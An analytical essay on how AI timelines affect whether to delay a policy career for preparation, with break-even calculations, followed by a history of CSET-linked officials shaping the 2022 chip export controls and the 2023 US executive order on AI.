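In a footnote to *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) estimated that delaying a policy career by one year reduces its lifetime impact by 10–20%. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied two days later with an estimate of 6.6%. If Todd is right, a year of preparation makes up for the delay when it makes a person about 7% more effective afterwards, which Todd thought "might be pretty achievable". If the reduction is 20%, the year has to make them 25% more effective.

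Trevor Levin, who posts on the forum as tlevin, wrote a post urging young effective altruists to try technical safety research, though the footnote was about policy careers. Levin withdrew that conclusion in May 2023 because policy work had come to look more promising and technical research less so.

### Why the two estimates differ

The footnote assumes that AI arrives in roughly 20 years and that a person gets about four promotions in that time, each of which triples their impact. It doesn't include the working, but the range is easy to reproduce. Split the 20 years into five stages of four years each, one before the first promotion and one after each of the four. If the first stage is worth 1 unit a year, the others are worth 3, 9, 27 and 81, and the whole career is worth

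4 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = 484 units.

Someone who starts a year late still has to spend four years in each junior stage. If the date AI arrives is fixed, they lose their last year at the top, which in this example is worth 81 times as much as their first year. That is 81 of the 484 units, or 17%. The loss is 13.5% if the fourth promotion comes only at the end of the 20 years, and about 20% if impact grows smoothly instead of in steps.

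Todd objected that for most people 20 years is a median, which leaves a 50% chance that AI comes later, in the second half of the career, when the person would be most effective. Todd preferred to assume a constant yearly chance that AI arrives and makes further policy work pointless. A 50% chance within 20 years works out at about 3.5% a year, and a 50% chance within ten years at about 6.5%. Todd's 6.6% estimate assumed a yearly chance of 5%, with productivity growing by 30% a year until it reached 100 times its starting level.

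Call the yearly chance *p*, and let *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ and so on be what a person achieves in the first, second and third years of their career. Work in the second year counts only if AI has not arrived by then, which has probability 1 − *p*. Work in the third year counts with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The expected value of the career is

*V* = *v*₁ + (1 − *p*)*v*₂ + (1 − *p*)²*v*₃ + …

A year's delay pushes every term back by one year, which multiplies each by another 1 − *p*. The delayed career is worth (1 − *p*)*V*, so the delay loses exactly a fraction *p* of the career's value. This holds for any growth curve that eventually levels off, which keeps the sum finite.

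With *p* at 5%, this gives a loss of 5%, a little below Todd's figure. The rest comes from retirement. A person who starts late but retires at the same age also loses their last working year. If that year makes up a share *s* of *V*, then

loss = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

With Todd's growth curve and a 40-year career, *s* is only 1.9%. The final year is worth 100 times the first, but there is a 14% chance that it comes before AI does. The total loss is 6.8%, and a career a year or two longer would account for the difference from 6.6%.

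The same formula covers the estimate in the footnote, where *p* is zero until the end date. The whole loss is then *s*, which is as high as 17% because the most senior year is certain to count. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the footnote's guess about promotions. If impact did not grow at all, the footnote's estimate would fall from 17% to 5%, while Todd's would fall only from 6.8% to 5.7%.

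This is a good reason to prefer Todd's approach, because nobody has measured how fast an official's influence grows. *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, reports that output typically rises two to five times as people advance in a career. But in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd suggested that ten years in government might make someone 10 or even 100 times more able to help.

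In reply, tlevin pointed out that the risk might stay low for a decade and then rise, in which case assuming a constant 5% undervalues work done in the meantime. Todd reran the model with a risk of 2% a year for the first ten years and 7% after that, and the loss from a delay rose to 8%. Most of the career's value lies in its later years, when the yearly risk is 7%, so a low-risk first decade doesn't make the loss small, though it would for someone whose best work comes early.

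### How much a delay has to add

Suppose a person who prepares first goes through the same stages as one who doesn't, but is more productive at every stage. The table shows how much more productive they must be to break even, using Todd's growth curve for the 40-year career.

| Yearly chance of running out of time | Median time left | One year, no retirement | One year, 40-year career | Three years, no retirement | Three years, 40-year career |
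|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5% | 7% | 17% | 24% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 11% | 12% | 37% | 41% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 25% | 25% | 95% | 96% |

As *p* rises, retirement matters less, because a person is less likely to reach it before AI arrives, and the length of the preparation matters more. At 20% a year, a three-year law degree has to nearly double what a person achieves in each later year to make up for the delay. Even ignoring retirement, a six-year doctorate has to increase it by 36% at a yearly chance of 5%, 88% at 10%, and 281% at 20%.

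A reader in January 2019 whose median forecast was around 2050 faced only about a 2% chance each year that time would run out. To be worthwhile, three years of preparation would have had to make them 17% more productive over a 40-year career. A good graduate degree could plausibly do that, so preparing first was comfortably worthwhile on the forecasts of the time. For someone in late 2026 whose median is two years away, the yearly chance is 29%, and three years of preparation would have to nearly triple their productivity.

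Lawsen (2023), an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation from Metaculus forecasts in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Metaculus users gave a 9% chance that AGI already existed by the site's definition and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later. If the 9% is excluded, a career delayed by six years keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person slightly more than twice as effective. Assuming a constant 12% chance each year that AGI arrives gives about the same result.

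Lawsen warned readers not to take the forecasts literally, since nobody can predict this reliably. That uncertainty should spread the probability over more years, both earlier and later. Lawsen concluded that how well a particular doctorate suits a person usually matters more than when advanced AI arrives. That seems right for someone deciding between median forecasts of 20 and 25 years, one commenter's example, but it is harder to accept when the medians are three and thirteen years, because the gain needed to justify three years of preparation falls from 96% to 24%.

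#### Whether degrees add that much

80,000 Hours uses earnings as evidence that preparation can raise productivity enough to justify the time it takes. College graduates in the US earn around 50% more over their lives than people who stopped at high school. Ignoring retirement, a four-year degree has to raise productivity by 23% to break even if the chance of time running out is 5% a year, by 52% if it is 10%, and by 144% if it is 20%. If earnings are a fair guide, starting college is clearly worthwhile at 5%, roughly breaks even at 10% and is a mistake at 20%.

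Another year of study is easier to justify for someone who has nearly finished a degree. 80,000 Hours cites the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate that the last year of college raises earnings by about 30%, compared with about 6% for each earlier year, because employers reward the completed degree. Even if the chance of time running out is 20% a year, the last year needs to add only 25% to be worthwhile. Earnings are a poor measure of influence over policy, but a completed degree probably matters there too, since many fellowships and senior posts require one.

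80,000 Hours also argues that a delay can be worthwhile even if a person has just five years left. Spending one year becoming 30% more productive leaves four years worth 1.3 each, or 5.2 in total, compared with 5 for starting at once. But this assumes that the person who starts at once never improves on the job. If their productivity would have grown by 30% a year anyway, a year of preparation means losing their fifth and most productive year of work, and the preparation has to raise their productivity by 46% to break even.

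### When preparation replaces the junior years

These calculations all assume that someone who prepares first still starts at the bottom, which is often untrue. In a comment under the post on doctorates, Lawsen argued that a doctorate removes the most junior years of a career rather than delaying all of it. The same is true of a policy master's, because someone who went into government straight from college would need at least two years to reach the grade where people with that degree start.

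Preparation takes away much less of a career's value if it counts as work experience. Suppose three years of preparation let someone start level with colleagues who have worked for three years. They then lose only what they would have done in those three years. On Todd's growth curve, that is 0.5% of the career's value if the yearly chance of time running out is 5%, and 9% if it is 20%. If they had to start at the bottom, they would lose 19% and 49%, respectively. A student choosing a degree should therefore find out which jobs its recent graduates got, and how long other people took to reach those jobs without it.

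A doctorate is also partly work. Lawsen compared it to an entry-level research job, except that students in the US often spend the first year or two mainly in classes. Even so, Collin Burns was only in the second year of his doctorate when his paper on AI safety appeared. Some careers require a doctorate, so skipping it means choosing a different career, which may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

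Most of this applies to research more than to policy. A doctoral student in machine learning can do safety research before graduating, but few doctoral students help write export rules. In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours says that doctorates generally aren't worth it for people interested in policy, because they can take more than six years and have limited benefits outside academia and some technical niches. It makes exceptions for people who have already started, for the shorter British doctorate, and for executive branch jobs where the title is valued.

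Some preparation needs no delay. A person can take a part-time master's while working in Washington, or learn the technical side of AI on the job. The original version of tlevin's post recommended months of studying technical safety research, even for people going into policy. A policy professional who posts as Locke_USA objected that three months of private study is worth little as a credential and leaves a strange gap on a CV. In more than three years of policy work, Locke_USA had never needed to tell useful safety research from useless, and would have asked three to five trusted people if necessary. tlevin then struck out much of the advice, but replied that an official still has to judge whom to trust.

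### What the model leaves out

Todd's model treats everything a person does after AI arrives as worthless. Lawsen doubted this, especially for the definitions of AGI that forecasting sites use, which an AI system could meet without ending the need for human officials. If work after AI arrives keeps even a tenth of its former value, the gain needed to justify three years of preparation drops from 96% to 19% on Todd's curve with a yearly chance of 20%, because most of a 40-year career comes after AI arrives. People who expect AI soon mostly expect it to do this kind of work itself, in which case even a tenth may be too much. But someone who expects a slow, messy transition has much less reason to hurry.

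Other omitted factors increase the loss from delay. One commenter on Lawsen's post argued that the same work is worth more if done earlier, because the AI safety community is growing. If it grows by 15% a year, recruiting someone a year sooner is worth 15% more. With a 5% yearly chance that time runs out, a one-year delay then leaves 0.95 ÷ 1.15 of the value, a loss of 17%. Delay also hurts research, because 100 people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years.

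Neither example is about government, where the effect may be the opposite. Lawsen replied that people who act shortly before AI arrives will know better what it looks like, and that leaders may become more useful as more junior people who need direction join a field. Both points fit the history of AI policy. A senior official in 2017 would have found almost no proposals worth adopting. In 2023, the same official could have started from Muehlhauser's list of twelve and hired staff who had read it.

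The model also assumes that a person chooses once and never reconsiders. A student can leave a degree if AI seems closer than expected, but joining one halfway is harder, which is a reason to start the degree. However, Lawsen also noted that if AI arrives early, it's too late to change course, while someone who hurried and turns out to have more time can always go back and study.

### If impact comes in a few short windows

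A more basic objection is that impact may not build up year by year. An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 contrasts an ordinary career with one spent close to the arrival of superintelligence. In an ordinary career, a person has a steady or gently rising impact each year for thirty years or more, so it makes sense to build credentials early. Close to superintelligence, a handful of critical opportunities may account for most of a person's impact, and nobody can reliably predict when they will come. The essay considers a six-year doctorate perfectly defensible in the first kind of career but close to insane in the second. It recommends preparing broadly, staying near the places where opportunities are likely to arise, and remaining free to move fast when one does.

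The main comparison is with March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID-19. According to the essay, some of the people who mattered most then had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right position and reacted quickly. They were not necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists.

80,000 Hours draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same event. Its November 2025 guide says COVID-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight, and people who switch to an issue only once a window opens may be too late. Both accounts could be true, since a crisis needs many people. Choosing between them would require a list of the people who influenced the response and what they had been doing in 2019, which neither source provides.

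The time available to prepare for a policy window varies widely. 80,000 Hours notes that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. Nobody could have trained for either after the event. But by 80,000 Hours' count, Congress took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer, long enough for someone to finish a doctorate and find a job.

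#### What the windows change

Unpredictable windows don't by themselves increase the loss from delay. If a window is equally likely to open in any year before AI arrives, the expected impact of a year is the chance of a window multiplied by what the person could do in it. That product can replace *v*₁, *v*₂ and the rest in the formula, and the loss from a delay is still *p*. The person's actual impact will depend much more on luck, but the average stays the same.

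The answer does change if the windows are concentrated in the next few years. The August essay predicts that the next one to four years will be critical. If nothing after the fourth year counts, and a person's productivity would otherwise stay constant, then to break even, one year of preparation has to make them a third more productive, two years have to double their productivity, and three years have to quadruple it, gains that few degrees could produce.

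A congressional aide can also respond to a policy window while still learning the job, which a full-time law student mostly can't do. 80,000 Hours lists this as an advantage of government work in its newer guide, because windows open and close quickly and people inside government are in a position to act. A junior job and a degree might add equally to someone's career capital, but only the job might place them where decisions are being made.

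Preparation may take less time than the patient strategy assumed. The essay's author has seen many smart but not extraordinary people go from knowing very little about policy to being top experts in some niche, and contributing significantly, within 12 months. This is possible because AI policy consists of many separate problems, some so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some so narrow that a focused person can read almost everything about them in a few months.

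The explanation is convincing for subject knowledge, and 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about brand-new fields, where there isn't yet much expertise to catch up with. But the evidence is one person's observation, and people who tried and failed are harder to notice. Learning the subject was also never the slow part of the patient strategy. Someone who became an expert in a year may still be waiting for a security clearance, and has had little time to win officials' trust. 80,000 Hours' figures suggest that politics and management are among the fields where people take longest to reach their peak. Americans in their sixties are more than four times as likely to be in Congress as those in their thirties.

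So fast learners will probably find it easier to advise decision-makers than to become one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Rashida Polk, a nurse who joined the Horizon fellowship. In under two years, she was working on Senate committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19 and the oversight of risky virus research. She changed fields quickly, but she brought eight years of nursing experience with her.

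#### The 2025 advice for short timelines

80,000 Hours tries to accommodate both views in its November 2025 guide. It still puts career capital first and tells people starting a policy career to avoid "tunnel vision" about AI jobs. Even an internship in Congress may advance a career more than an AI job that offers little practical knowledge and few contacts.

The guide says readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should probably focus on AI earlier while still building career capital. It suggests a short or part-time master's instead of a law degree or doctorate, fellowships such as Horizon or TechCongress that place people quickly, and jobs in congressional offices, where it says a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

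These suggestions fit the break-even calculations. A median of three to five years corresponds to a 13% to 21% chance each year that time runs out, so every extra year of full-time study is a large sacrifice. A part-time degree causes almost no delay, and an aide learns while already working near the decisions. But two or three years is still a large part of the time available, and someone who starts as an intern would reach an influential role only as that time was ending.

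In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it is often still worth investing in some career capital unless a person is highly confident that AGI is fairly likely by 2027 or earlier. It also says people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. When 80,000 Hours wrote this, 2027 was two years away. By late 2026, the exception applies to some of the best-known forecasters, and for them the guide's reasoning favours taking the most useful job they can get now.

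### One person's bet and a group's

Most people are unsure whether AI will arrive soon or late, so they need a way to combine the two cases. In the May 2026 interview, Todd described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

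Todd reported an argument for acting as if the fastest scenario were true. The world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would matter more, and people could adjust later if they turned out to have more time. The counterargument is that a student can do very little before 2029 but might do a great deal by 2035. Todd concluded that people should aim for the point where their growing ability to help balances the falling value of each person's help, and that for most people this point comes a bit later than the fastest scenario.

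The model gives a rough idea of the counterargument's strength. If a beginner gives equal odds to a 5% and a 20% yearly chance of time running out, Todd's growth curve makes the career worth about 21 times as much in the slower case, because the beginner has time to become senior. The slower case therefore dominates the average, and three years of preparation have to add only 26%, compared with 24% if the slower case were certain. For the two cases to count equally, a given piece of work would have to be 21 times more valuable in the faster one. Even then, preparation would have to add 52%, well below the 96% needed if the faster case were certain.

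For someone who is at the height of their influence and has 20 years left to work, the slower case is worth only 2.6 times as much as the faster one, so a modest difference in the value of the work could make the faster case matter more. This supports Todd's advice that established people can concentrate on the short scenarios while younger people mostly shouldn't. It also suggests that the field should not tell everyone to hurry, since many readers of career advice are students.

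A group can prepare for several dates at once, which one person can hardly do. It has reason to, because the hundredth person ready to act in 2028 probably adds less than the first few who will be senior in 2040. The commenter who raised the growth of the field suggested that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, a community might put 70% of its effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others, since work on short timelines may do more good. Fewer people than usual would then spend years building career capital, but some still would.

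The philosopher Toby Ord makes the fullest case for spreading bets in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026). Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. A constant yearly chance with the same 12-year median would give an 80% range of about 2 to 40 years, so Ord gives a very late arrival a much higher probability than Todd's model does.

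Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for AGI arriving early, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have focused on this too much. Ord lists valuable projects that take many years to produce results, including completing a doctorate and rising through a large organisation or government. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, because AGI seemed too close. There was enough time after all, and many people now working on those threats have told Ord that the book inspired them.

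Longer timelines also affect which career capital is useful. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will come in the presidential term after next, perhaps with different leading companies and a very different public mood. Close ties to the current administration could be of little use by then, and people who have spent years warning that AI was about to transform the world may have lost credibility.

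The case for a spread is harder to turn into advice for any one person. A commenter on Lawsen's post wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should do doctorates, and thought shorter timelines had probably lowered the number. Lawsen doubted that allocating people by a central plan made sense. A funder doesn't need such a detailed plan, because it can pay for both one-year fellowships and long degrees and let applicants choose. But a person who wants to fill a gap needs to know what everyone else is doing, and even Ord, who has followed the field longer than almost anyone, found that hard to tell.

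## From think tank to White House: the senior appointments of 2021 to 2023

By the end of 2021, several people from CSET, a think tank recently set up with funding from Open Philanthropy, were helping to run technology policy at the White House. Joe Biden had taken office that January, two years after 80,000 Hours published its advice. At that point, anyone who had read the advice when it came out and gone on to a policy master's was still a student.

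### How CSET turned a grant into officials

Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing pressure to act on AI, in ways nobody could predict in detail, so it paid for advice that officials could use when they needed it. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the founding grant of $55 million over five years, which Luke Muehlhauser investigated.

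Much of the case depended on Jason Matheny. He had directed IARPA, the research agency for the intelligence services, and in 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy privately asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about Matheny and concluded that they respected him. It also believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. He had worked for years in global health and had co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat without animals.

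Matheny recruited people officials already had reason to listen to, including a former senior CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a former Pentagon director of cyber policy plans. Helen Toner, who became director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy.

Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, said CSET's grant funding let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. They wrote reports and briefings with practical options for officials, who could then see which researchers knew their subject. One of CSET's original goals was to prepare its staff, students and affiliates for key policy roles, so by that standard it succeeded when a good researcher left for government.

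By late 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Former staff were working at the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress, and some current staff were there on fellowships. CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had added $42 million, which took its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Open Philanthropy's records list $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August.

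Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019 that if Matheny left, it would have to reconsider its support. He left for the White House in March 2021, and the larger of the two new grants came five months later. Evidently Open Philanthropy thought CSET could do without him, or saw his departure as a sign that the plan was working.

If CSET spent its founding grant evenly, it had used about $22 million by the time Biden took office in January 2021. At least four of its people joined the White House that year, which works out at $5.5 million each. But the grant also paid for CSET's research, and some of the four would probably have got similar jobs without CSET.

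### Who already had standing in 2019

| Person | Standing in 2019 | Posts after January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Former head of IARPA, member of the national AI commission, founder of CSET | Led White House policy on technology and national security; head of RAND from July 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Former National Security Council official under President Obama | Senior director for technology and national security, National Security Council |
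| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor and author of a book on cybersecurity | Director on the National Security Council staff, later White House special adviser on AI |
| Jeff Alstott | Programme manager at IARPA with a Cambridge doctorate | Posts at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Security Council; then RAND |
| Chris McGuire | State Department civil servant | National Security Council staff, eventually as deputy senior director |
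| Saif Khan | Researcher at the new CSET | White House work on chip policy |

Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan were well established before anyone could have followed the 2019 advice. Matheny held White House posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy at the same time. He went on to lead RAND (U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023)). Buchanan had been studying AI since about 2015. The host of a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recalled that Buchanan was already writing a guide to machine learning for policymakers when they met at Harvard in about 2016 (CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024)).

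Alstott was a scientist who had moved into government. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* lists research posts in the US and Singapore before he joined IARPA, where his portfolio included AI, biosecurity and forecasting. McGuire's career was closest to the ordinary civil service path that 80,000 Hours described. He spent a decade at the State Department, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and led research for the national AI commission.

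Khan is the closest example of someone who began around 2019 and was influential by 2023. Khan wrote about the chip supply chain at CSET, joined the administration by 2021 and helped design its most important AI policy. But Khan's post was junior to Chhabra's and Matheny's. Khan also hardly followed the patient strategy, becoming an expert on a narrow subject and publishing specific proposals within two years.

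So the senior posts went to people who were already senior, or nearly so. This is weak evidence against the patient strategy as a way to gain influence eventually, because people who read the advice in 2019 had only two years to follow it. Matheny's career resembles that strategy, but before 80,000 Hours published its article he had already risen to the top of a federal research agency, won the trust of the intelligence world and used both to work on AI.

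These careers also make the think tank look more useful as a last step before government than as a first job. CSET gave established people two years to develop proposals and a place to be noticed. Getting hired there was already difficult for someone without Matheny's record or Buchanan's doctorate.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The group's largest achievement in office was a set of export controls that the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT was released. The rules stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China (CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*). They also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

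The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, reconstructed the decision in 2025 from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Its account begins in 2019, when the first Trump administration required companies to get a licence before selling American technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The measure did much less damage than officials had promised, because companies argued that goods shipped from factories abroad were not American exports.

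In 2020, the administration used the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that extends US controls to goods made anywhere in the world with American technology. This let it stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying Huawei with chips that had never been in the United States. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces.

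Researchers at CSET and the national AI commission saw that the government could use the same tools against China's whole advanced chip industry. Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan co-authored CSET reports calling on the US and its allies to tighten controls. The commission recommended export controls in a 750-page report to Congress in 2021. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. The two overlapped, since Matheny was a member of the commission while he ran CSET.

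During Biden's presidential transition, the future officials were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. They later extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to cover sales by companies in other countries. Chhabra got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree. Several former officials called him a key architect of the policy.

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, were moving slowly. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with large military exercises, which one former official said created an "enabling environment" for the controls. That month the administration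 privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor to China, and it issued the full rules in October.

The work also affected policy beyond China. According to two people who spoke to The Wire China, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the US should not use the same rule against Russia, which was massing troops on Ukraine's border. The government applied the rule to Russia when it invaded two months later.

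#### How much of this was the group's doing

Several of the people who mattered most had no known connection to CSET or its funder. Trump's officials had shown that the legal tools worked. Sullivan backed the plan, and Biden approved it but told his staff to keep it narrow and "use a scalpel". The Commerce Department issued the rules and had to enforce them. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls there, said the US went first to show its allies that it was willing to bear some of the cost. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow.

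Buchanan gives Sullivan much of the credit in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview recorded in late 2025. He says Sullivan and other senior staff listened to a small group who cared about computing power while most of Washington was thinking about COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan names Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Teddy Collins and himself as its members.

The US would probably have imposed further controls on Chinese chipmaking without this group, because the Trump administration had already imposed some and they were popular with both parties in Congress. The group more likely influenced the focus on AI chips and the early timing. After ChatGPT, many officials would have seen why those chips mattered, but by then Nvidia would have been selling the H100 to China. This estimate relies heavily on accounts from the people involved, who have reason to remember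 their own part as important.

#### Knowing the subject and knowing the government

The officials could move quickly because they had published their ideas while they were still outside government. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the group had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, long before the policy. In the summer of 2020, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the US should worry less about who had the most data and more about who had the most computing power.

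Getting the government to act was harder. In one meeting, a colleague told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but they were dealing with practice. Buchanan said that in 2021 he did not understand how the government makes decisions, how to run meetings or how to build a coalition of agencies. He learned much of this from Chhabra. This supports the claim that experience inside government is valuable, but also suggests that a team can do well if only some members have it.

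The group had picked the right subject years ahead and had both kinds of knowledge, but it still made technical mistakes and could not foresee how companies would respond. Nvidia soon designed two weaker chips, the A800 and H800, that it could legally sell to China. The Commerce Department banned those sales in October 2023. Buchanan said that with hindsight he would have used the 2023 measure of chip performance from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, much earlier. His interviewer pointed out that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls.

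### Rivalry with China and worry about AI

The controls fit poorly with the reasons Open Philanthropy gave for founding CSET. In 2019, Open Philanthropy thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, that superiority is different from security because it does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races, and it warned that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make such risks much worse. Three years later, superiority was the stated aim of the best-known policy that former CSET staff had worked on. In September 2022, Sullivan announced that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips.

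The Biden administration's public reasons for the controls were mostly about China's military. Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the military argument was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition. Chhabra has defended the controls on national security grounds. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that without them the US would be in "a much tighter race".

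Buchanan's account is the most useful on motives because he separates his own beliefs from the group's arguments for the policy. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 model and research on scaling laws, the regular relationship between computing power and performance, had convinced him that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power. But he told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The official justification included the use of the same chips for work on nuclear weapons and codes.

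Rivalry with China is therefore enough to explain why the president and four departments agreed. The expectation that AI would become very powerful helps explain why a few officials pushed for controls on AI chips as early as 2021. That expectation is different from a fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. When Buchanan said in an interview that a lead in computing power "buys us time", he wanted the time used to bring AI into defence and intelligence work before other countries did.

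Some of the group may also have hoped that a larger lead would leave American companies room to be careful. The public evidence can't settle this, because an official with that hope had good reason to argue for the controls on grounds that colleagues would accept. It is also unclear whether the hope was right. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the controls may have convinced its government that it was in a race. The policy shows that people from this network could get the government to act, but it is still unclear whether they made advanced AI safer.

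### Borrowing staff from universities

Buchanan did not have to give up his professorship to work for Biden. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, the federal government can borrow a person from a university or nonprofit for a fixed period, known as an IPA assignment. The home institution usually keeps paying the person's salary and benefits. Agencies can use these assignments to fill difficult vacancies with specialists, who do not have to work their way up through the civil service grades first. The arrangement mainly helps people who already have expertise and an employer willing to lend them.

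According to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law and described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the act to hire Buchanan from Georgetown to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

Critics allege a conflict of interest, arguing that people with ties to an investor in the AI company Anthropic made policy that suited the company. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money, and got most of its own from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time that Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz,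 a Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI staff on loan to them might be serving "their organizations' funders and not the American people".

Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the act to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

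Buchanan was arguing publicly for a focus on computing power in 2020, before Moskovitz made the investment, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. The monthly reimbursements also mean that taxpayers, rather than Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's work in the White House in the end. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of the former Google head Eric Schmidt, came closer to paying officials directly. It indirectly paid the salaries of some staff at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Politico reporting recounted in *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022).

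These points don't answer a subtler criticism. Donors usually support people who already agree with them, and paying for a think tank makes those people easier for a new administration to find and hire. A wealthy donor's view can therefore gain influence in government without anyone giving or taking an order. Anyone who thinks the donor is right about AI will see this as successful philanthropy, but a voter who disagrees has no comparable way to put officials in the White House. Buchanan's later work as an adviser to Anthropic, which he disclosed to ChinaTalk, has not improved critics' view of the arrangement.

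### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and took over RAND the next month. Open Philanthropy soon supported him there too, first with $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, which he used for a technology policy training programme and a research fund (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*). It gave another $10.5 million in October 2023 (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*).

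The training programme offered some of CSET's freedom within a much older institution with about 2,000 staff. Fellows could choose how to spend about 80% of their time, and spent the rest on analysis for policymakers. Matheny said in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* that hiring was among the most important decisions any organisation made, and quoted the Washington saying that "personnel is policy".

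Alstott had also moved from the White House to RAND, where he became founding director of its Center for Technology and Security Policy (SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025)). On 19 September 2023, he gave a Senate subcommittee a list of six measures. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, proposed that the government should:

- make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations
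- require developers of the most powerful models to protect them from theft
- have independent assessors test those models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones
- give companies and agencies a safe way to share safety problems
- make suppliers of synthetic DNA and the machines that produce it check their customers
- screen orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences

Biden signed the executive order six weeks later, and parts of it were very similar to Alstott's suggestions. He had said that the security rules might apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, several times more than any earlier system had used. The order used the same number as its main reporting threshold. It also covered large computing clusters and the screening of synthetic DNA.

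Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Matheny in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the order had captured all six proposals. He overstated the match, because the order required companies to report the results of their own safety tests, while Alstott had wanted independent assessments and a way to stop a release.

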